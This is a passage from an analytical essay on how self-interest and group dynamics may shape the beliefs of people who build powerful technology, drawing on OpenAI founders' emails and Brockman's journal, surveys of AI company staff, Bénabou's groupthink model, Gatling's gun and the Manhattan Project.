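They also shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and concluded that OpenAI shouldn't make one possible for Musk either. A founder who judged her own plan by the standard she applied to a rival's would be much less likely to fool herself.

They also admitted that they had let the prospect of "financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and so had not pushed on the question of control. "We thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" they wrote. They compared themselves with AI experts who don't take safety seriously because they don't really believe they will build AGI. They said they had also been afraid to raise their concerns, in case Musk and Altman thought less of them or left.

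This is the clearest example in the papers of people catching their own bias. In August they had called one person's absolute control unacceptable. Three weeks later they were ready to sign terms that could lead to it, then noticed that they hadn't thought about the problem because of the money. Evidently, the bias blind spot doesn't prevent everyone from noticing their own bias.

But people can be wrong about why they did something, and the confession was also useful. Apologizing made it easier to accuse Musk of wanting too much power, and refusing his terms left more power for the other three. Still, the admission about money worked against them by giving Musk a good reason to distrust them. They had also offered to give up their equity and personal control and to make themselves easy to fire, if that was what it took to work with him.

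Having to make a final commitment seems to have helped them, because it forced them to imagine living with the result. Altman seems to have helped too. By their account, he "stood his ground" on long-term control while they were ready to ignore it. Yet they also questioned his motives, asking why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since his stated reasons had changed, and whether AGI was really his main motivation. Like the changing rival in the replacement argument, the changing reasons may mean that he started from the conclusion, but the email doesn't include those reasons. Sutskever raised doubts about Altman again in memos to OpenAI's board in 2023.

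Musk answered nine minutes later that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a startup. He declared that "Discussions are over" and didn't respond to the argument about control. He was expressing a belief about the other founders' motives, and they had just given him evidence for it. But he had wanted more than half of the shares in the same startup, and he mentioned no similar problem with his own position.

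Altman wrote back that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Two days later, Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to continue with the nonprofit, and that Altman had lost a lot of trust in them. Altman had also mentioned a possible donor who disliked the move to a for-profit and might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. So OpenAI could raise money under either structure, although far more from investors than from donors.

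### Brockman's journal

Brockman also kept private notes on his computer, which Musk's side calls a diary. In one entry, he wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics", according to Fortune (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that he also asked whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick.

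The entry shows that Brockman knew he had a stake. He considers his fortune alongside his freedom and his doubts about Musk. He doesn't argue that OpenAI's mission requires him to be rich, so these lines alone don't show that money distorted what he believed.

Reports disagree about when he wrote it. Fortune puts it in September 2017. If he wrote it before the "Honest Thoughts" email, it records the thinking he apologised for in that email. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, places it a few days after Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. If that is right, he may still have been thinking about his fortune after admitting that the prospect of money had misled him.

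In his deposition, Brockman said becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation but "it definitely mattered", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026). At the trial in May 2026, he testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him why he had not donated most of it to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Musk's side also cited the statement in OpenAI's founding documents that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person", according to The Information. But Brockman could not have known in 2017 what his stake would be worth, so the $1 billion he hoped for then is better evidence of what might have influenced him.

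Brockman had good reasons to want a for-profit company, whatever he stood to gain. Sutskever had estimated in July 2017 that the hardware for AGI might cost up to $10 billion, and Musk, whose interests were different, said that donors would "run to the hills" at that figure. But the need for investors doesn't settle how much the founders should own. Brockman and Sutskever had offered to give up their equity, so they evidently thought the plan could work without it. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI lost people almost entirely over pay. Shares could help it recruit, which supports giving them to staff but doesn't justify any particular fortune for Brockman. If money biased his judgement, it most likely did so on the question of his own stake, because a sound case for raising capital can easily seem to justify the founders' shares too.

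On November 6, 2017, Brockman wrote about whether he and the others could tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit. They were considering a "b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. He decided they couldn't say it, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He went on to work out what they could say instead: "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape". The lie would have been assuring Musk of a commitment they might soon drop, though The Next Web later summarised him as calling the nonprofit mission itself "a lie".

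Other parts of the entry are less favourable to him. He wrote of Musk, "The true answer is that we want him out". He expected Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end", because they still wanted the for-profit but without him. He thought it would be wrong, and "pretty morally bankrupt", to "steal" the nonprofit from Musk by converting it without him. He also had pride and power at stake, as well as money. He wrote that they had a "great position of power" which could quickly disappear, and that if their fundraising succeeded they would have shown Musk that "we can outperform him even at something he's great at".

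Someone deceiving himself would hardly have written this. Brockman seems to have known what he wanted and what Musk could fairly say about it. He was lying if he promised Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit while planning otherwise, but not if he told Musk only about his doubts. Fortune reports that he and Altman had given Musk that assurance at a meeting that day. OpenAI says that nobody lied, because Brockman and Sutskever never accepted Musk's terms for a commitment, which included two more board seats for Musk and a promise not to quit for some time.

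OpenAI announced a for-profit arm in March 2019, about a year after Musk left. Brockman could reasonably think this was different from the conversion he had condemned, since Musk had left by choice and OpenAI says he supported its plan to raise billions of dollars. But Brockman may also have found this distinction convincing because he needed some way to distinguish the two.

### The moral high ground

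Musk and Brockman both thought that OpenAI's good reputation was valuable. According to notes of a call in September 2017, Musk said that they must "tell the story and not lose moral high ground" while they moved away from the nonprofit. On January 31, 2018, Brockman wrote in an email to Musk and the other founders that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground". To keep it, he thought, OpenAI had to try its best to remain a nonprofit, put more effort into safety, give governments unbiased advice, and "be perceived" as a place that did good for other researchers.

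Calling morality a tool isn't necessarily cynical, since an honest campaigner could also say that a good reputation is useful. In the same list, Brockman wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI would not risk destroying the world in a close race. It would be odd to include these points if he cared only about appearances.

The email is still poor evidence of what Brockman privately believed, because he was trying to persuade Musk, who had threatened that afternoon to reduce his involvement to almost nothing. Twelve weeks earlier, Brockman had written in his notes that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp". But he had also listed a well-funded nonprofit as his second choice, so his promise to try to remain a nonprofit could have been sincere. Making the case to Musk may also have strengthened his own belief in it, as preparing a speech did for the debaters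 Schwardmann and colleagues studied.

Brockman wrote in the email that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. This was plainly overconfident, as nobody had done so by 2021. It was also a very convenient belief, because OpenAI would have been right to grow as fast as possible if it alone could make AGI safe.

But OpenAI's founders were just as optimistic about things unrelated to whether they deserved power. In July 2017, Sutskever predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, and that by the end of August OpenAI would solve adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool an AI model. General optimism could explain all of these forecasts, although Sutskever was writing to a donor, who might give more if progress looked fast.

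Musk was confident in the other direction. In December 2018, ten months after leaving OpenAI to work on AI at Tesla, he put its chance of being relevant at "0%. Not 1%", unless it dramatically changed how it worked and what it could spend. He compared OpenAI with Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, and wrote that Bezos's ego kept him from seeing that Blue Origin was hopelessly behind Musk's own company, SpaceX. The forecast suited someone who had recently quit, but Musk added that he hoped he was wrong. OpenAI went on to raise billions of dollars, so his forecast for an OpenAI without that money was never tested. His remark about Bezos is the kind of judgement that Pronin, Lin and Ross studied, since people easily notice how ego affects someone else's forecast.

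### Selective quotation and the verdict

Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman's notes to argue that the founders had deceived him. On January 16, 2026, OpenAI replied that the lawyers had quoted selectively, and published longer extracts beside the short ones. The clearest case is the notes of the September 2017 call. Musk's filing said that he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". In the notes, he says that they need to work out how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is also a B-corp or an ordinary company. A reader of the short version would think Musk was resisting a change he was helping to plan.

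OpenAI's criticism of that quotation is fair, but OpenAI also chose which passages to publish. Tom's Hardware points out that OpenAI's reply didn't address the $1 billion entry. Both sides had strong reasons to read the notes in their own favour. Musk runs xAI, which competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI was defending its structure and its founders' wealth. The longer extracts don't clear Brockman, since they include his remark about wanting Musk out.

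In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the case before trial. She wrote that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" that he intended to deceive Musk about keeping the nonprofit, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026). At that stage a judge decides only whether there is enough evidence for a trial, so she wasn't finding that he had deceived anyone. She also set aside questions about when the founders made their statements, which she said could matter for the time limit on Musk's claims.

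The verdict in May 2026 was that Musk had brought his claims too late. It did not decide whether OpenAI's founders had misled him, and the judge's January order does not prove that they had.

The papers also do not show that OpenAI's founders were more self-interested than those of other AI companies. Brockman wrote down his motives in a journal, and a court case later made them public. A founder with the same motives who kept no journal, or who was never sued, would have left much less public evidence of them.

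## How a company comes to share a convenient belief

OpenAI's founders were few enough to argue in a single email thread, but Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, and most people at a frontier AI company had no say in whether it should exist. If nearly all of them think their company is right to build powerful AI, an outsider may suspect that thousands of people have deceived themselves in the same way.

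A company's staff can also come to agree in other ways. People who disagree may never join, or may leave, which is a selection effect. Colleagues may make an unwelcome fact harder to face. Or the work may be so divided that nobody has to judge it as a whole. Of these, only the influence of colleagues requires motivated reasoning.

### Who joins and who leaves

Suppose an AI company offers jobs to 1,000 candidates, whose estimates of the risk of catastrophe are spread evenly from 0 to 40%. Only those who put the risk below 10% accept. The company gains 250 employees whose average estimate is 5%, compared with 20% among all the candidates. This gap arises without anyone reasoning badly or changing their mind.

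Suppose also that the candidates who put the risk above 30% join a campaign against the company. There are also 250 of them, and their average estimate is 35%. The employees' and campaigners' averages are now 30 points apart, and each group may think the other is dishonest or deluded. If the average of all the candidates is about right, each group's average is off by about 15 points. But the best-informed people might be those with the lowest estimates or those with the highest, and we can't tell from these numbers.

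People in either group can easily overrate what their agreement proves. A new employee meets 249 clever colleagues who all put the risk below 10%, and naturally takes this as evidence that the risk is low. But she would find the same agreement at any company that hired this way. She would learn more by asking the people who turned the job down.

Departures can keep a company's average estimate low even when the news is bad. Suppose alarming test results raise every employee's estimate by 5 points, so they now run from 5 to 15%. If everyone above 10% resigns, the 125 who remain have an average of 7.5%. The company's average has risen by only half as much as it would have if everyone had stayed, even though each person took full account of the news.

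*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with the technology. Nolan's sources were former employees, some of whom also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes a *New Yorker* account of an earlier disagreement. In 2017 Page Hedley, an adviser whom Amodei had hired, suggested that OpenAI might avoid an arms race by building a coalition of AI companies. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. This is one person's memory of a meeting, but if people who thought like Hedley later left, the remaining staff would have agreed with each other more without anyone being persuaded.

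The example of the 1,000 candidates doesn't fit Anthropic exactly, because its early staff were unusually worried about AI. Nolan reports that most of them came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to try to do the most good. People in those circles who thought a new company would only speed up the race had little reason to apply. So Anthropic probably selected people who thought that AI was dangerous and that a careful company could make it less dangerous. Its staff could have a realistic view of the danger and still be far too confident in the replacement argument.

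The same distinction matters for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Alexander points out that Amodei was discussing the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the technology industry. This is good evidence that his stake didn't create his fear. But the convenient belief, that he should build the technology himself, seems to have come later. In a 2017 interview that Alexander quotes, Amodei worried about a growing number of organisations working on AI and hoped they could be made to cooperate. Four years later he co-founded another one, Anthropic. He may have reasonably concluded from his time at OpenAI that cooperation was failing, or he may have found the idea of leading a company easier to accept once he could lead one.

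Anthropic's growth may also have changed who joins. The small group of worried researchers that recruits joined in 2021 had become one of the world's most valuable companies by 2026. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision.

Jasmine Sun, a writer who studies the culture of AI researchers in San Francisco, told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that many young workers want a job at an AI company because they fear a "permanent underclass" of people who own no part of one. A friend of hers, a doctoral student at Berkeley, estimated that half of her cohort was graduating early to take such jobs. Sun has also seen independent writers and policy experts leave their roles for them. If such people join, the companies gain staff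 who already expect AI to transform the economy, and fewer informed people remain outside to disagree.

Concern about status may discourage others from working on safety at all. Qureshi, who conducted the interview, says "doomer" has become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label. Sun thinks this steers impressionable young people away from careful work. She says the label matters less inside the AI companies, where many people are worried about catastrophe.

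### People who left at a cost

Money and colleagues don't completely determine what people believe, and a few people have been willing to give up a fortune to disagree. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage it, although Alexander writes that this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying it was "gambling with our lives". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters.

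These cases show that a person can have a large stake and still reach an unwelcome conclusion, which Kunda's theory allows when the arguments are strong enough. The sacrifices are good evidence of sincerity, but they don't show that Kokotajlo is right to put the chance of AI killing everyone at about 80%, or that the colleagues who stayed are wrong.

When worried employees leave a company, those who remain are less worried on average, and a manager can truthfully report that morale has improved. Some departures are involuntary. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over a "breach of trust", an account they dispute. Nobody knows how many people became just as worried but stayed, whether for the money or because they thought they could do more good inside. Those who stay quietly get no press coverage, so we can't tell from the famous resignations how often people's stake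 in a company outweighs their worries.

Critics of the companies are also a selected group. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, so the researchers he knows are unlikely to be a random sample. Alexander cites a broader survey of 1,580 AI researchers from 2024. Most of those who answered were academics with no company affiliation, and over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. So people outside campaigns are worried too, although the survey had no question about which company was the most dangerous.

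### How denial can spread

Selection leaves each person's beliefs alone. Roland Bénabou, whose work with Jean Tirole treats beliefs as something people value, has also tried to explain how colleagues can change them. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, describes a group working on a joint project. Each member either works or doesn't, and later receives

*θ* × [*α* × own effort + (1 − *α*) × colleagues' average effort].

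Effort is 1 for a member who works and 0 for one who doesn't. Nobody knows the project's value, *θ*, at the start. It is high if the news is good, and low or even negative if the news is bad. The number *α* is how much a member's fate depends on their own work rather than on everyone else's.

All the members see the same news. If it is bad, they can accept it and stop working, or ignore it, explain it away or forget it, and carry on. Carrying on is a harmful mistake, but in the meantime they enjoy looking forward to success. Bénabou found that each member's choice depends on how colleagues respond to the same news, even if nobody pressures anyone.

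Suppose a project is worth 10 if the news is good and −10 if it is bad, and a member's own effort accounts for a fifth of the result and her colleagues' effort for the rest. The news is bad. If her colleagues accept it, they stop working, and if she accepts it too, she expects 0. If they are in denial, they keep working, and she expects −8 if she accepts the news, even after she stops working herself. If she can convince herself that the news was good, she expects 10 in either case. Accepting the truth therefore lowers her expected result by 10 among realists and by 18 among people in denial. Carrying on harms her equally in both groups, so she is more tempted to deny the news when her colleagues do.

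The opposite happens if the project would still do some good after bad news. Suppose it would then be worth 2, which is too little to justify her effort but still useful to the group.

| Project's value after bad news | What she expects if she and her colleagues all accept the news | What she expects if she accepts it and they are in denial |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | −8 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.6 |

Here her colleagues' misplaced enthusiasm benefits her, so the more of them are in denial, the easier it is for her to face the truth. This limits how far denial spreads. On the harmful project, realism can spread just as denial can, because colleagues who face the facts will stop, which leaves her with less to dread. Bénabou calls the whole pattern the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

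On a harmful project, the same group can sometimes settle into either realism or denial. If *q* is the chance, judged beforehand, that the news will be good, and *θ*H and *θ*L are the project's values after good and bad news, this is possible when

(1 − *q*)(*θ*H − *θ*L) < (1 − *α*)(−*θ*L).

The left side represents the temptation to believe in the project that a member would feel without colleagues, and the right side is the loss that colleagues' denial inflicts on that member. In the example, if good news was 90% likely, the left side is 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the right side is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the condition holds. Two companies with identical staff and test results could then reach opposite conclusions, provided that hope matters enough to tempt their staff but not so much that they would deceive themselves in any company. If a member's own effort counted for 95% of the result, the right side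 would fall to 0.5 and the condition would fail, so each company would have only one stable outcome.

Bénabou expected collective denial to be most likely where a new and complex technology usually pays off but occasionally leads to disaster, and people cannot easily get out. Frontier AI companies work on such a technology. Their researchers can easily resign, but resigning wouldn't protect them from a catastrophe that affected everyone. Bénabou mentions global warming as a problem of this kind. By the same reasoning, denial could spread from one AI company to another, since a researcher who faces the danger must also face that rival companies will carry on.

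Worse news doesn't reliably end a shared delusion. If people's fates are loosely tied, sufficiently bad news makes them "snap out" of it because the consequences of their own mistakes are too severe. If their fates are closely tied, such news can frighten a realistic group into denial. The model also explains why optimism can help a new company but endanger it later. A few founders who ignore discouraging news about a harmless product may persist and succeed, but the same habit is dangerous once the company is building something that could do great harm.

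In companies with managers, Bénabou's model predicts that employees will adopt their leaders' realism or denial, because a leader's decisions affect employees more than theirs affect the leader. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes *The Washington Post* as saying that Amodei leads his staff through essays, long memos and talks to the whole company twice a month. This gives him a way to shape what they believe, but he could do that by ordinary persuasion, which the model does not include. A leader who keeps warning about catastrophe might also spread both realism about the danger and confidence in the company's plan.

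Evidence for the model comes mostly from outside AI. Bénabou cites a study by Cheng and colleagues of managers who packaged mortgages into securities before the 2008 financial crisis. These managers were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than property lawyers or analysts of other industries, and slower to sell as prices fell. They were risking their own money, so they seem to have believed what their industry was telling its customers. But people who were already optimistic about housing may have been more likely to choose that work, which would explain the result. Bénabou wrote in 2013 that nobody had formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm. His model shows that denial could spread among rational people who see the same facts, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

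### When nobody judges the whole

A company can also act on a belief that none of its employees has examined. Suppose ten teams each check one safeguard on a new model, and each correctly finds a 2% chance that its safeguard will fail. Every team considers this acceptable and approves the release. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one safeguard will fail is about 18%, but nobody has the job of deciding whether that is acceptable.

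For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, academia and open-source projects. The engineers often thought the questions in responsible AI guidelines were outside their power, abilities or job. They built components that other people would combine into products, and many thought someone earlier or later in the chain should deal with the harms. This belief could be a convenient excuse, but it could also be accurate, since an engineer who writes a general-purpose component may not know who will use it.

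People who say nothing may still disagree with their employer. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns, which ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist at all. Their organisations' incentives and fear for their own jobs limited what the practitioners did about these concerns, and even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve them. An outsider who saw only what their companies released might have concluded that everyone there was content.

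Few of these people worked on frontier AI, and the interviews predate the spread of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Agents may have made it harder for anyone to see the whole of a company's work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August, AI agents worked six hours interactively for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Human attention is now the bottleneck, and staff are building tools to monitor the agents instead of reading all their output. Good tools could give one person a better overview than any manager had before, but if the tools are poor, employees will approve work that no one at the company has read.

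### What researchers tell an interviewer

Sun's interviews are the closest thing to a newer study of practitioners inside frontier AI companies. She spent about an hour off the record with each researcher, some of them friends or acquaintances, asking what they expected AI to do to the world. When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades, almost all of them, whatever their politics, had no idea. They expected AI to eliminate many jobs within a few years, and Sun found it "not an uncommon belief" among researchers that there was perhaps a 10% chance of it killing everybody.

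She then asked why they were building it. The most common answer was that they hoped AI would end disease, make goods cheap and free people from work they disliked. Many also thought that somebody would build it anyway, and some added that they could at least make it safer or get a share of the profits. A few influential people in the wider AI community did not care whether humans stayed in control, or even preferred that AI take over. One said he was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be running things. Sun stressed that this was a minority view, and Qureshi suggested in the interview that some of it might be posturing.

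The researchers readily accepted some very bad news, so simple denial doesn't explain their answers. But much of that news was bad for other people. A researcher with valuable shares has less to fear from mass unemployment than the 17-year-old does, and so less need to deny it. In Bénabou's model, people avoid facts that threaten their own future. The possibility that AI will kill everyone threatens the researchers' future too, yet many of them accepted it. If they were in denial about anything, it was more likely about whether their own work improved the outcome.

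Selection could explain both the hope of a better world and the belief that AI is inevitable, since people without them have less reason to join an AI company. Both could also spread among colleagues, or be well founded. Wanting a share of the profits is an incentive, but it doesn't necessarily distort anyone's beliefs. Sun interviewed people who had already joined, many of whom she knew, so her interviews are better evidence of which motives exist than of how common each one is or where it came from.

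### What Anthropic's staff expect

An Anthropic study, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), found that 91% of responding Anthropic staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of those staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while 5% of US workers expected this of their own jobs.

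*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, reports that in August 1,334 employees answered an internal poll and 10,980 American adults answered a survey through an online panel. Between 12 and 21% of the adults chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers excluded these answers. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. If the "don't know" answers were counted as people who didn't expect a Nobel-level discovery, the public's 39% would fall to between 31 and 34%. When the question was repeated in September, 44% of adults expected such a discovery. The gap between staff and the public remains large in both cases.

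Better information could explain much of the gap. The staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do, but their experience of using it differed. Among adults who used AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Wilmers and colleagues also found that individual employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools. People who watch each model outperform the last have good reason to expect the next one to be better. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in experience of AI's abilities.

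Selection could produce the same gap, because someone who expected AI to stall would be less likely to join Anthropic. It could also have affected the poll. If the company was nearly as large in August as in November, only about a quarter of the staff answered, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to take part. Contagion is possible too, since high expectations are good for the value of the employees' shares and make their work seem important. But the staff also expected AI to take over much of their own work, and those who expected it to do more of their job expected higher unemployment, as did the general public. Wishful thinkers would probably have avoided that conclusion.

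The survey was about AI's abilities and its effects on work and the economy, not about whether Anthropic should be building it. An employee could be right that AI will soon make great discoveries but wrong that Anthropic makes the world safer, and what happens by 2030 will test only the first belief. To trace the origins of both beliefs, Anthropic could ask applicants about them before making any offers and again a year later, including those who went to work elsewhere. A difference between recruits and other applicants at the start would suggest selection, while a difference that appeared only later would suggest that recruits had learned or absorbed something at work. Comparing recruits with customers who use the same models just as heavily, but own no shares and have no colleagues at Anthropic, could help show whether it was learned or absorbed.

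## What earlier builders of powerful technology said about it

Tracking how AI researchers' beliefs change would take years, but people who built earlier technologies have left letters, memos and sworn testimony, some of it from decades after they started. In them, the builders explained why they were doing the work, and sometimes why they continued after their original reason no longer applied.

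A reason for building something usually depends on a factual premise. Someone who builds a weapon because an enemy is building one assumes that the enemy really is building it. If that stops being true, the builder should stop or find another reason. A justification has outlived its premise when people keep using it or acting on it after the premise is no longer true. They may have wanted the conclusion all along, or they may have had several good reasons and mentioned only one.

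### Gatling's labour-saving gun

Richard Gatling mostly invented farm machinery until the American Civil War. He patented a rapid-fire gun in November 1862, according to American Heritage's *1862 One Hundred and Twenty-five Years Ago* (1987). He explained why in an 1877 letter to a friend, quoted by HistoryNet. In 1861 he had watched troops leave Indianapolis almost daily and the wounded, sick and dead come back, and most of the dead had died of sickness. He reasoned that if a gun let one man do "as much battle duty as a hundred", armies could be much smaller and fewer men would be exposed to battle and disease.

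Gatling was right about disease, which killed roughly twice as many Civil War soldiers as combat did, but he misjudged how generals would use his gun. A general could cut an army of 100,000 to 1,000 and keep the same firepower, but he would do so only if he wanted no more firepower than before and the enemy had no such guns. If both sides had them, each would do better to keep its 100,000 men and give the guns to as many as possible. In the First World War, countries with far better machine guns than Gatling's mobilised more than 60 million men.

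By 1877 Gatling's gun had made him famous, and the US Army had been using it for a decade. That August, after a wave of railway strikes and riots, the Gatling Gun Company wrote to the president of the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad. Hurry Up Harry's *[O]ne Gatling with a full supply of ammunition, can clear a street* (2013) transcribes the letter, in which the company advised him to prepare "to meet violence by superior force and skill" and said that one Gatling "can clear a street or track, and keep it clear". Gatling was still saying that year that his gun would save soldiers from dying of fever, but that reason didn't apply to the use his company was proposing to the railroad.

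Gatling's letter to his friend is weak evidence of what he thought in 1861, because he wrote it about sixteen years later, when he had good reason to remember his motive as humane. *The Development of the Gatling Gun* (American Society of Arms Collectors, 1991) adds that a friend, the future president Benjamin Harrison, had encouraged him to work on weapons. Both accounts could be true. Gatling may have believed the humane one from the start, or come to believe it as the gun succeeded.

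### The bomb that Germany didn't build

The scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had a much stronger reason to start. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and many physicists who had fled Europe feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. In 1939 one of them, Leo Szilard, wrote a letter urging the United States to begin work, which Albert Einstein signed. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, at first tried to put the idea of a bomb out of his mind. "My fear was that someone would put the idea into practice", he wrote in 1985, in a passage quoted by The Independent. He added that doing it himself had not occurred to him.

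John Lansdale, a wartime security officer, later testified that the Manhattan Project's leaders had thought that Germany was far ahead and that whichever nation got the bomb first would win the war. They were wrong about Germany's lead, but this was an honest error, since they had little information and underestimating the enemy would have been disastrous. Lansdale's testimony is in Polenberg (2002), *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an edited transcript of the 1954 hearing on whether Oppenheimer, the former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, should keep his security clearance.

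The project also gave physicists influence they had never had before. Oppenheimer testified that after the war the government asked him for advice "over and over", and his lawyer estimated that Oppenheimer had spent about half his working time since 1945 on government boards and committees.

#### Rotblat leaves

Rotblat's doubts began in March 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, he recalls a dinner at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat didn't claim to remember Groves's exact words. The Soviet Union was then an ally, and thousands of its soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany. In a passage quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he still stayed for several more months because the Germans might find a shortcut to a bomb. When he learned late in 1944 that they had given up on one,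 he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Rotblat also recorded why others stayed. The most common reason they gave was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Some were willing to wait longer, because they accepted that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that together these groups were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let someone else decide how their work would be used.

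These reasons differ in how much self-deception they involve. A scientist can stay to protect his career while thinking the project is wrong, and curiosity doesn't require a false belief either. But scientists who put off the moral question until after the test would be asking it too late to stop the bomb from being built, and this is where curiosity is most likely to have distorted their judgement. The argument about Japan was better, because the United States had been fighting Japan since 1941 and nobody had to invent a new enemy once Germany was no longer a reason to build the bomb.

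Rotblat relied on conversations, some of them decades old, and because he had left, he had his own reasons to remember the people who stayed as less scrupulous. But he was also hard on himself, writing that he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation.

Rotblat's colleagues could not easily learn from his example. Security officers had compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to take atomic secrets to the Soviets. He showed that parts of it were invented, and the intelligence chief conceded that it was worthless, but still forbade him to discuss why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. In January 1945, his colleagues at Los Alamos would therefore have known that he had gone home, but not that he had decided the work was no longer justified.

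#### Working harder after the reason had gone

In 1954, Oppenheimer's lawyer asked him whether the tempo of work on the bomb had changed after Germany surrendered in May 1945. He replied that it had, "but it was upward". He could not think of any time when he and his colleagues had worked harder to speed things up than between the surrender and the use of the bomb. They wanted it ready, if needed, before the war ended. Groves even rejected changes that would have used the bomb's scarce material more efficiently, because they would have caused some delay.

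Fear of Germany alone doesn't explain this. One possible explanation is that the aim had become ending the war with Japan, since a bomb ready sooner might save more lives. Another is that people who were close to finishing something very difficult did not want the war to end before they could. Oppenheimer's testimony supports both.

Hans Bethe, who led the laboratory's theoretical physicists, was "unhappy to admit" that he had paid little attention to moral questions during the war. He testified that he and his colleagues had a hard job to do and wanted to get it done, and that they started to think about the moral implications only when the bomb fell on Japan, or perhaps slightly before. His account suggests that many of them kept working in the spring of 1945 without weighing a new justification against the old one.

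#### Szilard's petition and Teller's reply

Szilard did notice that the original reason for building the bomb no longer held. On July 17, 1945, the day after the first test explosion, he and 69 others at the project's Chicago laboratory addressed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) to Truman. They wrote that they had feared an atomic attack on the United States, and that the only defence might be to strike back with the same weapon, but that with Germany defeated "this danger is averted". They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the surrender terms in detail and refused them, and even then to consider his moral responsibilities first.

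Szilard had first wanted to avoid using the bomb at all costs, but the petition was milder, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). It also did not ask anyone to stop building bombs. Szilard had separated the reason for having the weapon from the reasons for using it, and argued that whether to use it was still an open question. Groves and the military worked to keep the petition from Truman, who never saw it.

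Scientists in Chicago, who had finished most of their part of the work, may have found it easier to reconsider than those at Los Alamos, who were racing to complete theirs. Oppenheimer recalled that Chicago was "the hotbed of this discussion" and that he had heard very little of it at Los Alamos. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that many people signed at the project's Oak Ridge site before the military authorities stopped it, so the number of signatures doesn't measure how many scientists agreed.

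Szilard had also asked for help from Edward Teller, a Los Alamos physicist later known as the father of the hydrogen bomb. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, Teller (1945) refused, without presenting himself as noble. He wrote that he had "no hope of clearing my conscience". He had worked on the bomb "because the problems interested me", and couldn't claim to have done so out of duty.

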